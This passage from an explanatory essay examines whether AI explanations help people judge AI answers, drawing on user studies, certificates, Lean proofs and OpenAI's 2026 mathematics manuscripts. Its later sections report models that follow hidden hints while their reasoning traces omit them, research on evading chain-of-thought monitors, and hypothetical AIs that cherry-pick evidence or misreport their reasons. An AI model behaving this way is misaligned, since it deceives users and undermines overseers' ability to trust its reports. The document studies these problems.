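| Palod and colleagues | One-sided case | +13.6 | +3.8 | +9.8 |
| Palod and colleagues | Full reasoning trace | +14.6 | −0.2 | +14.8 |
| Palod and colleagues | Summary of the trace | +5.6 | −3.2 | +8.8 |
| Palod and colleagues | Arguments on both sides | +7.3 | −7.3 | +14.6 |

Palod and colleagues' figures do not support their conclusion that only the arguments on both sides helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw arguments on both sides judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, and so did people who saw the full reasoning trace. The trace readers reached that score by accepting many more right answers, while those who saw both sides accepted a few more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Seeing both sides is therefore better when accepting a wrong answer would do serious harm. But the groups were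 so small that the 7.3-point fall in wrong answers accepted has a standard error of about 7 points and could easily be chance.

Palod and colleagues also claim that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations increased "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. By this measure, people who saw only the answer did worst, with 47.3% of their accepted answers wrong, compared with 43.9% for one-sided explanations, 41.9% for reasoning traces and 40.9% for arguments on both sides. Palod and colleagues suggest that people who saw only the answer did badly because they knew too little to judge it. If so, the explanations gave the other groups some useful information, though possibly not much.

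The effect may depend on how much a reader knows. Before seeing each AI answer, participants said whether they could solve the problem. When they said they could not, those who saw a one-sided case judged 51.2% of answers correctly, about as well as guessing, compared with 46.7% for those who saw only the answer and 58.9% for those who saw the trace. When participants said they knew the answer immediately, those who saw only the AI's answer judged 80% correctly, and no explanation improved on this. Each of these groups contains few judgements, so these figures are even less certain than the overall ones.

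Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided cases, even though a different model had written them after DeepSeek R1 had answered, but for only 56.5% of the traces, which DeepSeek R1 had generated while working on the problem.

Finding an explanation helpful made people much more willing to accept the answer. The published percentages imply that people found the explanation helpful for 113 answers and unhelpful for 87. They accepted 98 of the 113 (87%), but only 31 of the 87 (36%). The difference in accuracy was much smaller, with 62 of the 113 answers right (55%), compared with 38 of the 87 (44%). Someone who accepted every answer with a helpful explanation and rejected the rest would have judged about 56% correctly, which is not much better than guessing.

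### What wrong explanations leave behind

An AI can also give a right answer for the wrong reasons, so the reader may make a good decision but learn something false. In *Don't be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) tested this with 160 people who had to identify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Participants classified six photographs alone, then twelve more, in most cases with help from GPT-4o, and finally another six alone. The AI's classification was always right, but one group of 40 saw explanations that didn't fit it.

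| Help from the AI | Accuracy with help | Accuracy afterwards, alone | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Classification only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Classification and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Classification and incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

The AI was always right, so people's accuracy with its help is simply how often they accepted its answer. People who saw incorrect explanations rejected the right answer 14% of the time, about twice as often as people who saw correct ones. Some of them may have noticed that the explanation did not fit the building. They could check by opening a description of the three styles at any time during this part.

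Spitzer and colleagues describe the later results as a misinformation effect, in which incorrect explanations damage what people know. The evidence for this is mixed. When people worked alone afterwards, those who had seen incorrect explanations did worse than those who had seen correct ones, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The people who had seen incorrect explanations did about as well as people who had seen only the classifications, and better than people who had received no help. They seem to have learned something from seeing twelve correctly labelled buildings, despite the explanations.

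The damage was clearer when people described the three styles in words at the end. A language model scored the descriptions, and people who had seen incorrect explanations scored lower than those who had seen only the classifications. This difference remained significant after correction. They could still often recognise the styles but were worse at explaining how to tell them apart, which could matter if they later had to teach someone else or judge a building that did not resemble the examples.

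Spitzer and colleagues tested wrong explanations but not wrong classifications. If both were wrong, the harm could last longer, because people would have no correct labels to learn from.

### When the AI is usually right

Kim et al. and Palod et al. each made half of the AI's answers wrong so that they could measure how people respond to mistakes without asking hundreds of questions. Chatbots are often more reliable than that in ordinary use. Marcoccia et al. tried the film questions on three newer systems, GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed the hardest question but often answered the others correctly.

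The AI's accuracy affects which kind of explanation is best. The next table shows how often people would end up with the right answer if the AI made fewer mistakes, estimated from the acceptance rates in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

| What readers see | AI right 50% of the time | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 44.5% | 55.9% | 62.7% |
| Answer and explanation | 47.7% | 63.0% | 72.1% |
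| Answer and links | 52.6% | 63.0% | 69.2% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 51.5% | 65.7% | 74.2% |

When the AI is right half the time, people do best with links alone. When it is right 90% of the time, they do best with an explanation and links, because the explanation persuades them to accept more of the many right answers. At that accuracy, out of 100 answers, they would reject about six fewer right ones than with links alone but accept about one more wrong one. Links alone would be better only if accepting a wrong answer were at least seven times as bad as rejecting a right one, which could well be true of a drug dose but not of a quiz question.

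These estimates assume that the AI's accuracy doesn't affect how often people accept its right answers or its wrong ones. But people who rarely see a mistake would probably check less and accept more of both. Marusich and colleagues, like Bansal and colleagues, told participants after each decision whether they had been right, which gave them a chance to learn when to distrust the AI. Someone who asks a chatbot a question at home often never finds out whether the answer was right.

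The participants also spent little time checking. Most of these experiments recruited crowdworkers, who are paid through websites to complete short tasks. Kim and colleagues' participants spent about 50 to 90 seconds on each question. The researchers had earlier watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud, and those people opened sources 64% of the time, compared with 26% in the online experiment. Being watched may have made them more careful, but the gap suggests that people can check more than crowdworkers usually do. A doctor or engineer making a serious decision might check even more, and would know more about the subject.

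The AI systems are also old now. Marusich and colleagues generated explanations with newer models and found them so similar in style and accuracy that they would not expect very different results. That comparison covered predictions from short profiles, where no explanation could establish the right answer. On mathematical or scientific problems, a stronger model may make its remaining mistakes on harder questions, where fewer readers could find them.

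## When explanations help people catch errors

In most of these experiments, explanations did little to help people reject wrong answers, and sometimes led them to accept more wrong answers. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer.

Their main example is a maze. Suppose an AI says a maze has a way through. Without an explanation, a person can trust the AI, ignore it, or search for a route, which may mean trying every branch. If the AI draws its route, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. They then need to solve the maze themselves only if the AI's route fails.

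A check like this can make even a poor AI useful. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right 10% of the time, but whose explanations always reveal whether it is right. Someone who is right 80% of the time on their own can accept the AI's correct answers and work out the rest. They will then be right on the AI's 10% and on 80% of the other 90%, or 82% in all. This assumes the AI's correct answers aren't concentrated on images the person finds easy. If the AI were right 80% of the time, the person would reach 96% with its help.

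Most explanations are less conclusive. The most common kind in this research shows which features most influenced the AI's answer, for example by highlighting words. As in the earlier examples, highlights can let a reader verify where Einstein was born but not whether a film review is favourable.

Explanations can sometimes reveal an error. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer and its explanation highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. Fok and Weld give two reasons why this seldom helps much. An AI often makes mistakes for reasons that look plausible, so the highlights don't reveal them. It can also be right for a bad reason, in which case a doctor who distrusts the explanation may reject a correct diagnosis. Even a doctor who avoids that mistake has to make the diagnosis from scratch.

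Even a drawn route is less useful if the question changes slightly. Suppose a maze has three exits and the AI has to say which is nearest. If it draws a route to one exit, the reader still has to find routes to the other two. Fok and Weld predict that people working with the AI would outperform either working alone if the AI drew the shortest routes to all three exits, but not if it drew the shortest route to only one. In a maze without loops, there is only one route to each exit, so the reader could compare the lengths of the three routes. With loops, the reader would also have to trust that the AI hadn't missed a shortcut.

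### Twenty-nine results

To support their theory, Fok and Weld collected 29 results from 25 papers. For each result, they recorded whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer and whether the study found complementary performance, meaning that the person and the AI together did better than either alone.

| Explanation allowed verification | Complementary performance | Results |
|---|---|---|
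| No | No | 21 |
| No | Yes, but also without the explanation | 3 |
| Yes | Yes | 5 |

Two of the three unclear results come from Bansal and colleagues, who found that people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence. The five successes involved quiz questions, questions about Wikipedia articles, mazes, and two sets of multiple-choice questions with interactive explanations.

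The pattern fits the theory perfectly, and a random choice of five of the 29 explanations would have had only about a 1 in 119,000 chance of matching the five successes. But Fok and Weld did not choose at random which explanations to count as allowing verification. They were summarising published results, so they presumably knew which explanations had worked, and they give no procedure for deciding which ones allowed verification. Their classification may therefore reflect the results, since it's easy to find a reason why people could have checked an explanation once you know that it helped.

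Two of the results show how much judgement it takes to decide whether an explanation allows verification. In both experiments, people answered multiple-choice questions about long texts with the help of written arguments. Fok and Weld decided that the arguments allowed verification in the experiment that succeeded, where they were interactive, but not in the one that failed. Being able to question an AI may well make its answer easier to check, but the distinction would be more convincing if someone who hadn't seen the results had made it.

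### The cost of checking

One way to avoid this problem is to set in advance how hard the checking will be. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) did this in five maze experiments with 731 people, reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. The researchers registered their predictions about maze size, explanation format and pay before collecting the data.

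Each maze had four possible exits, one of them correct. A simulated AI usually picked the correct exit 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Some people saw only the AI's choice, while others also saw a highlighted route to it. The route was valid when the AI was right and went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), highlighted routes made people accept fewer wrong answers and become more accurate. In 10-by-10 mazes, the routes made no detectable difference, probably because finding the way out was almost as easy as following the route. In 25-by-25 mazes, any benefit was too small to distinguish from chance.

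Other people got the route in words, such as "left, left, up, right". These directions contained the same information as the line, and anyone who followed them carefully would have found the wall. But people who got them accepted about as many wrong answers as people who got no explanation, whatever the size of the maze. An explanation that makes checking possible may not help if checking takes too much effort.

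Vasconcelos and colleagues think people weigh this effort against what they could gain. In another experiment, 114 people solved the largest mazes for a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents per correct answer, and they accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when the bonus was larger. Suppose an AI is wrong on one maze in five. Correcting all its mistakes would earn someone an average of 10 cents more per maze with the larger bonus, but only a fifth of a cent more with the smaller one, and few people would follow a long route through a maze for so little.

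Accepting a wrong answer can therefore be a sensible choice. Fok and Weld similarly argue that if a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time, the person should follow the AI when unsure, even though it will occasionally be wrong. They would judge people's reliance on an AI by whether it could be expected to do better than the person, not by how each answer turned out.

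Vasconcelos and colleagues also tried to make the AI's mistakes as obvious as possible. In one version, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and the 15 people who saw this version accepted none of the wrong answers. Each person saw only about three wrong answers, so the true acceptance rate could still be several per cent. A real AI that could mark where its route failed could also look for a better one, so there would be less need for a person to catch the mistake.

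Checking the route was also unusually informative in the mazes, because a route through a wall always meant that the AI had chosen the wrong exit. In practice, an AI might draw a bad route to the right exit, so someone who noticed that the route crossed a wall would still not know whether the answer was wrong.

### Hard to solve and hard to judge

Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, found that explanations helped least with hard problems, although the maze results might suggest they help most. They asked 200 people to read short biographies and decide whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. Everyone saw an AI's prediction, and about half also saw highlights of the words that counted most for and against it.

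The researchers chose 14 biographies that the AI had misclassified. They measured each one's difficulty by how much people disagreed about it when working without the AI. On easy biographies, people who saw highlights accepted fewer wrong predictions than people who didn't. This benefit shrank as the biographies got harder and disappeared for the hardest ones.

The tasks in the two experiments were hard for different reasons. A large maze takes a long time to solve, but it has only one correct exit, and a highlighted route is fairly easy to check. A hard biography has more than one plausible occupation. For example, if someone works with patients and teaches at a university, highlighting "university" shows why the AI chose "professor" but not whether "physician" would be better. On an easy biography, the reader already knows the answer, so a strange highlight may confirm that the AI has made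 a mistake.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that explanations like these could help people supervise many easy decisions, such as clear-cut content moderation cases. But even on easy biographies, people who saw the AI's wrong prediction, whether or not they also saw highlights, were less accurate than people working alone.

The evidence is also weaker than for the mazes. The change in the benefit with difficulty was barely statistically significant for acceptance of wrong predictions (p = 0.039) and not significant for accuracy (p = 0.118). When the researchers compared people's answers with those given without the AI, they found no significant difference between the groups at any level of difficulty. Many of the 14 biographies were of similar, middling difficulty, so the results for easy and hard ones depend on just a few.

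### Visual puzzles and logic questions

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, found that explanations had very different effects on two tasks. The first, from the experiment described earlier, was a visual puzzle in which people choose the missing panel in a grid of shapes. On this task, explanations raised people's confidence but not their accuracy, and they didn't help when the AI was wrong either.

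In a second experiment, 100 people, split into five groups of 20, each solved ten puzzles. The researchers chose the puzzles so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. People working alone were right 24.6% of the time, while the groups with AI help were right 53.5% to 60.5% of the time. No form of extra information was clearly better than the AI's answer alone.

People who saw written explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 16.2% of the AI's mistakes, meaning they rejected the wrong answer and chose the right one. This was the lowest rate for any group with AI help. The highest was 37.5%, for people who saw the probability that another AI gave to each option. These differences could be due to chance, and the groups did not all see the same puzzles.

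A program could also use the probabilities without showing them to anyone. Cohen and colleagues considered a program that accepts the AI's answer whenever the AI's first choice is more than 10 percentage points ahead of its second, and otherwise keeps the person's answer. Using answers people had already given, they calculated that this program would have been right 69.5% of the time, more often than any of the groups. It still needs to be tested with new people.

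The third experiment gave 80 people ten LSAT questions with answers from ChatGPT-5, of which six were right and four were wrong.

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation written by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
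| Explanation written by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

ChatGPT-5's explanations raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points compared with seeing only its answers. About 16 of those points came from accepting more right answers and 8 from correcting more wrong ones. People who saw these explanations were the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%. The experiment had no group working without the AI, so it did not directly test whether people who saw the explanations also did better than people working alone. They probably did, since people who saw only the AI's answers were right less than half the time.

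An earlier version of the paper emphasised a "persuasion paradox", in which explanations make people more confident and more reliant on AI without improving their decisions. The current version drops the phrase and argues that the best form of help depends on the task. This view fits the LSAT results better, although even with the best explanations, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

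The difference between the two tasks could come from how easily readers can check the explanations. An LSAT question contains the argument that readers have to judge, so they can compare each step of an explanation with the text. To check a written explanation of a visual puzzle, they have to match its words to shapes, much as people with written maze routes had to match "left, left, up" to the maze. The earlier version of Cohen and colleagues' paper gave a similar account, based on the mental effort of turning words into pictures.

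The researchers asked ChatGPT-5 to comment on every option in each LSAT question, but asked Claude to explain only what it thought was the best answer to each puzzle. Comments on every option let a reader compare the AI's choice with the alternatives, so the benefit might come from the format of the explanations rather than from the task.

But the expert explanations in the new experiment came from Bansal and colleagues' LSAT experiment, whose explanations Fok and Weld had classed as not allowing verification. People who saw them did much worse than people who saw ChatGPT-5's. Nobody separately measured whether either set allowed verification. Defending the theory by saying that ChatGPT-5's explanations did and the experts' did not would again mean deciding which explanations were checkable after seeing which ones worked.

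The tasks also used different models, and each group had only 20 people. On the LSAT questions, the 20-point difference in corrected mistakes comes from 80 judgements per group, all about the same four wrong answers. That difference is about 2.7 standard errors if the judgements are independent, but each person made several, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The paper also reports identical test statistics for corrected mistakes and overall accuracy, which may be a copying error. The advantage in overall accuracy is large, but it might not hold for other questions.

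### Evidence beside the explanation

The links to sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment seemed to help, but people seldom opened them. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) made the evidence easier to reach. They showed 208 people eight claims, each with an AI's verdict and two documents that opened in the same window with a click. Half the verdicts were wrong.

One example was the claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The documents showed that the claim came from a distorted quotation. According to the original, a windmill on a good site could generate that much energy in three years or less. A reader could learn this from the documents without relying on the AI's account of them.

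In early trials, participants judged whether each claim was true, and they often concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI. Warren and colleagues therefore had people in the main experiment choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. Everyone saw the AI's certainty as a percentage. One group saw no real explanation, one saw reasons for the verdict, and one saw reasons for the AI's level of certainty. The discrimination column is calculated by subtraction.

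| Explanation | Correct-answer acceptance | Wrong-answer acceptance | Discrimination | People who opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 points | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 points | 57% |
| Reasons for the AI's certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 points | 55% |

All but three of the 208 people opened at least one document. People with explanations were less likely to open every document, but they told right verdicts from wrong ones about as well as people without explanations. Some used the explanations to look for mistakes. One participant wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

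Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations don't necessarily increase overreliance when people have access to the evidence. This may be true, but their experiment is not a strong test of it. Giving reasons for the verdict raised acceptance of wrong answers by 4 points, with a standard error of about 4 points, so the true effect could be as large as the nearly 7-point increase that Kim and colleagues found. Every participant also had the documents, so the experiment couldn't measure how much the documents themselves helped.

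People could not always judge the evidence they were given. The researchers had left out the names of the sources, and some participants looked for other signs of reliability. They often took statistics as a sign that a document was credible, although they could not tell where the numbers came from.

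## Why a checkable justification need not describe how the AI reached its conclusion

A statistic from an unknown source is open to doubt, but anyone can check that 89 × 97 is 8,633 without knowing where the factors came from. In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery (how someone arrives at an idea) from the context of justification (how they show that it holds up). For example, the chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. He told this story 25 years after proposing the structure, and chemists hadn't needed it because they could test predictions about benzene's compounds based on the ring.

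Readers can check an AI's claim that 8,633 is not prime by multiplying the factors it gives, 89 and 97. The product doesn't depend on how the AI found those factors, so once readers have done the multiplication, an account of that process can't make the conclusion any more or less certain.

Unlike this check, many useful checks miss some false conclusions. How many they miss may differ from one AI to another, so readers who rely on such checks have some reason to care where an answer came from.

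### Faithful, checkable, both or neither

An explanation can be faithful without being checkable, and checkable without being faithful.

| Explanation | Faithful | Checkable |
|---|---|---|
| A simple program divides 8,633 by each prime in turn, stops at 89, and reports this search and the result, 89 × 97 | Yes | Yes |
| A chatbot remembers the two factors from its training data but reports the same search | No | Yes |
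| A program predicts that a student will pass an exam and shows the exact formula it used | Yes | No |
| A chatbot suggests a diagnosis because the user hinted at it, but cites symptoms that fit several illnesses | No | No |

The chatbot that remembers the factors of 8,633 misleads the reader about how it found them, but the factors are correct. With the exam prediction, the reader knows exactly where the answer came from but can't check whether it is right until the exam.

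### Programs that return evidence with their answers

Programmers faced a similar problem long before chatbots, because a hidden bug can also make a program return a wrong answer. In *Certifying Algorithms*, McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2011) recommend writing programs that return a certificate with every answer. The user, or a much simpler program, can then check the certificate without examining the program that produced it.

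Suppose a host asks a program whether guests can be seated at two tables so that no two people who dislike each other sit together. If the answer is yes, the program also returns a seating plan, which the host can check against the list of feuding pairs. If the answer is no, it returns a loop with an odd number of guests, such as Ann, Ben, Cara, Dan and Eve, in which each person dislikes the next and Eve dislikes Ann. If Ann sits at table 1, Ben has to sit at table 2, Cara at table 1, Dan at table 2, and Eve at table 1 with Ann.

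A network is bipartite if its points can be split into two groups with no links inside either group. Every network either is bipartite or contains an odd loop, so a correct program can always return the two groups or an odd loop as a certificate. The check on factors, by contrast, worked in only one direction. Three-colouring also seems to be one-sided, because nobody has found a short certificate that works for every network where three colours aren't enough.

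Mehlhorn and his co-author Stefan Näher had learned the value of certificates from their own software library, LEDA. It included a test for whether a network can be drawn without crossing lines, and the test once wrongly reported that a network could not. A later version returned a certificate with each answer, either such a drawing or a small part of the network that makes one impossible. But a certificate shows only that one answer is correct, and the program could still be wrong about the next network.

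George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) applies the idea to programs from strangers. A computer's owner sets a safety rule, for example that a program may read only its own part of the memory. Whoever supplies a program also supplies a formal proof that it follows the rule. The owner's computer reads the program, works out what must be true for it to follow the rule, and checks that the proof establishes exactly that.

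The owner doesn't need to know who wrote the program or how they found the proof. If someone tampers with the program on the way, either the proof no longer matches the program or the altered program still follows the rule. But a program that follows the rule may still be useless, because the proof shows only that it follows the rule.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can get similar assurance from Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. Someone states the theorem in Lean, and a person or an AI writes a proof. Lean breaks the proof into basic logical steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each one. Readers don't need to understand or trust the AI, because the kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow. They still have to check that the proof adds no assumptions and doesn't use "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

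The kernel can't check whether the theorem in Lean means what people think it means. Suppose someone defines a prime as a number that isn't divisible by any whole number from 2 up to and including itself. Every number divides itself, so the range should have stopped one short. Under this definition, no number above 1 is prime, and the kernel would accept a valid proof that 8,629 is not prime, although it is.

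Mistakes like this are common. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes how researchers translated theorems from 50 papers into Lean by hand and reviewed the translations. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of them. For seven other papers, the audits found that the published theorem was false as written because it left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. FormalConjectures, a collection of 3,604 formal statements, had accepted 511 corrections to misstated theorems by 2 October 2026.

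Readers therefore usually have much less to check. They still have to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the original claim, but the kernel checks the proof. The comparison requires someone who knows both Lean and the subject, and other readers have to trust that person.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, on 372 open problems. OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had put many of the proofs into Lean and would add more. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of the problems, or roughly 156, have complete Lean proofs. For the rest, readers had only a written argument or a partial formal proof. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes the repository's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

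*What the Machine Invented* (2026) lists 38 of the 372 groups of results and labels 19 as having a formal proof of the main result. One of these results is that five colours are not enough to colour a flat plane so that points exactly one unit apart always have different colours. Another is a faster way to multiply matrices (large tables of numbers). Five more groups had formal proofs only of supporting or related results. The labels record which files OpenAI supplied, not whether Lean accepts them.

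Other fields had less coverage. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he found seven of them relevant and only one verified in Lean.

A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two relied on the faulty part. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the company says its own audit found the problems, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told *Scientific American* that he expected most of the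 results to be right or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious. He was mainly worried about the results without Lean proofs.

The written arguments are also hard to check by reading. ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* describes a mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

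Other AI systems can help find mistakes. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) used an AI tool called OSVerify to review 11 OpenAI preprints. In each preprint, it found a significant mistake that OpenAI's own models had missed, and experts confirmed the mistakes. The main conclusions still held after the mistakes were corrected. Nie and colleagues do not say whether these preprints were part of the October release.

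OSVerify first looks for possible mistakes and then judges each one separately, because assessing one alleged mistake should be easier than assessing a whole proof. In a test on research-level problems, the same model scored 0.68 when judging whole solutions and 0.90 when judging alleged mistakes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An expert who can see that a step fails doesn't need to know how OSVerify found the mistake.

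But a proof can still be wrong even if reviewers find no errors in it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an early draft of a number theory proof that went through twelve rounds of review by AI models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. None of the rounds found an error, but OSVerify then found one.

One of the best-supported results in the release is about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the primes are spread out. In a 199-page paper, OpenAI's model showed that the function has no zeros in a region where mathematicians had never been able to rule them out. The formal statement is nine lines long and takes its definition of the function from Lean's standard mathematical library, so Leech and colleagues see little room for a misstatement. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026)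 reports that human experts had also worked through the proof by 19 October. For the release as a whole, Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, which says where the important zeros of the zeta function lie. He released 17 million lines of Lean instead of a paper in English. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had accepted every step. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all these programs had unnoticed bugs. This overlooks the possibility that the Lean code misstates the hypothesis, but the statement takes only a few lines, so experts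 can check it quickly. They can therefore know that the hypothesis is true long before they understand why.

### When the formal proof isn't the written one

A Lean proof can also differ from the paper it accompanies. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and published both a written proof and a Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that their arguments sometimes differ. In one step, the Lean proof needs bounds on five extra derivatives of a function, while the paper needs only four, so the Lean result is weaker. In another, the two proofs reach different bounds by different methods.

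Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT an incorrect proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the proof in Lean. The incorrect proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 when x is 0, while the original expression equals 1. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Because the theorem was true, ChatGPT could produce a proof that Lean accepted by replacing the argument instead of translating it.

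Bastounis and colleagues claim that the Lean proof doesn't show OpenAI's written proof to be right, though they don't say the written proof is wrong. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. The mismatch matters to mathematicians who want to reuse a result from the middle of the paper, because Lean may have checked a different version of that result. People who only want to know whether the theorem is true can ignore the mismatch.

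### What reasoning traces leave out

A language model's reasoning trace may also differ from the process that produced its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested this by adding misleading cues to multiple-choice questions. In one version, the correct answer to every example question was (A). GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong. Such cues reduced accuracy by as much as 36%, but the models' written reasoning hardly ever mentioned them.

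In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on newer models that write long reasoning traces. They looked at cases where adding a hint made the model switch to the hinted answer, which suggests it had used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

Reasoning traces may be more faithful in ordinary use. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) added no hints to their questions. They asked models whether one thing was bigger or older than another, then asked the reverse, and looked for models that justified contradictory answers. They estimated that this happened at a rate of 13% for GPT-4o mini, but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it wrote a reasoning trace.

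How much a trace reveals also depends on the task. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) argues that traces reveal more when a model can't solve the problem without writing out its working. Following a hint to choose (A) takes no working, so a model can easily follow the hint without mentioning it.

Outsiders can't compare the model's reasoning with the result for most of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, because OpenAI published summaries of the reasoning for only ten results. Leech and colleagues object to calling these compressed accounts "reasoning traces".

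A certificate is just as strong if the AI misreports how it reached its conclusion. If a chatbot gets the factors 89 and 97 from a hint but claims to have found them by a long search, the two numbers still multiply to 8,633. An unfaithful trace misleads readers about the conclusion only if they use the trace as evidence, for example by assuming that an answer is right because the AI seems to have worked carefully.

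### When the process matters

Sometimes the conclusion is about the AI itself. If someone asks a chatbot whether it recommended a product because a company paid for the recommendation, a false account of the process is also a wrong answer. Even an accurate list of the product's good qualities wouldn't settle the question. A better test would be to remove the payment and see whether the recommendation changes, much as Turpin and colleagues changed the cues. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports OpenAI's statement that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Lean can confirm the theorems but not this account of how the model found them.

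The process also matters when an AI chooses which evidence to show. Suppose it shows a reader five studies of a drug that all found a benefit. Suppose also that a study finds a benefit 70% of the time if the drug works and 30% of the time if it doesn't. If these were the only studies the AI found, the likelihood ratio is (70/30)⁵, or about 69, and a reader who was 50% sure that the drug works should now be about 99% sure.

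But the AI may have found twenty studies and planned to show five favourable ones if it could. A useless drug would produce at least five favourable studies out of twenty about 76% of the time, and a working drug would almost always do so. The likelihood ratio is then only about 1.3, so a reader who started at 50% should be about 57% sure that the drug works. All five studies could be real and accurately reported in both cases. A valid proof doesn't have this weakness, because no undisclosed evidence could overturn it.

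Many explanations mix steps that readers can check with steps they have to trust. One of OpenAI's manuscripts concludes that no general procedure can decide whether an equation has a solution in fractions. It relies on two other results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues described the manuscript. Someone could check every line of it and still not know whether its conclusion was true. Similarly, if an AI says it ran a simulation, readers need to know that it did, and a log from the computer would help more than a longer argument.

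Finally, checking past answers may not show how an AI will behave on new cases. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) found that a model could tell almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from. Pneumonia was much more common in some hospitals than others, so the model could use an X-ray's source to predict pneumonia without seeing any sign of disease. In three of five comparisons, models did worse on X-rays from hospitals they had not trained on.

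By OpenAI's count, its model solved 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it attempted, or about 9%. Sutherland has called on OpenAI to publish the failures too. The failures don't affect whether a theorem with a valid Lean proof is true, but publishing them would help mathematicians predict which problems the model could solve next.

### Models simple enough to follow

Some decisions, such as whether to release a prisoner who might reoffend, must be made before anyone can supply a certificate. Cynthia Rudin (2019) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* that high-stakes decisions should rely on models that people can follow from start to finish.

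Rudin objects to using a black box (a model that is secret or too complicated to follow) and adding a separate explanation of what it does. An explanation that matched the black box in every case could replace it. If the explanation matches in only 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and people may not know which ones.

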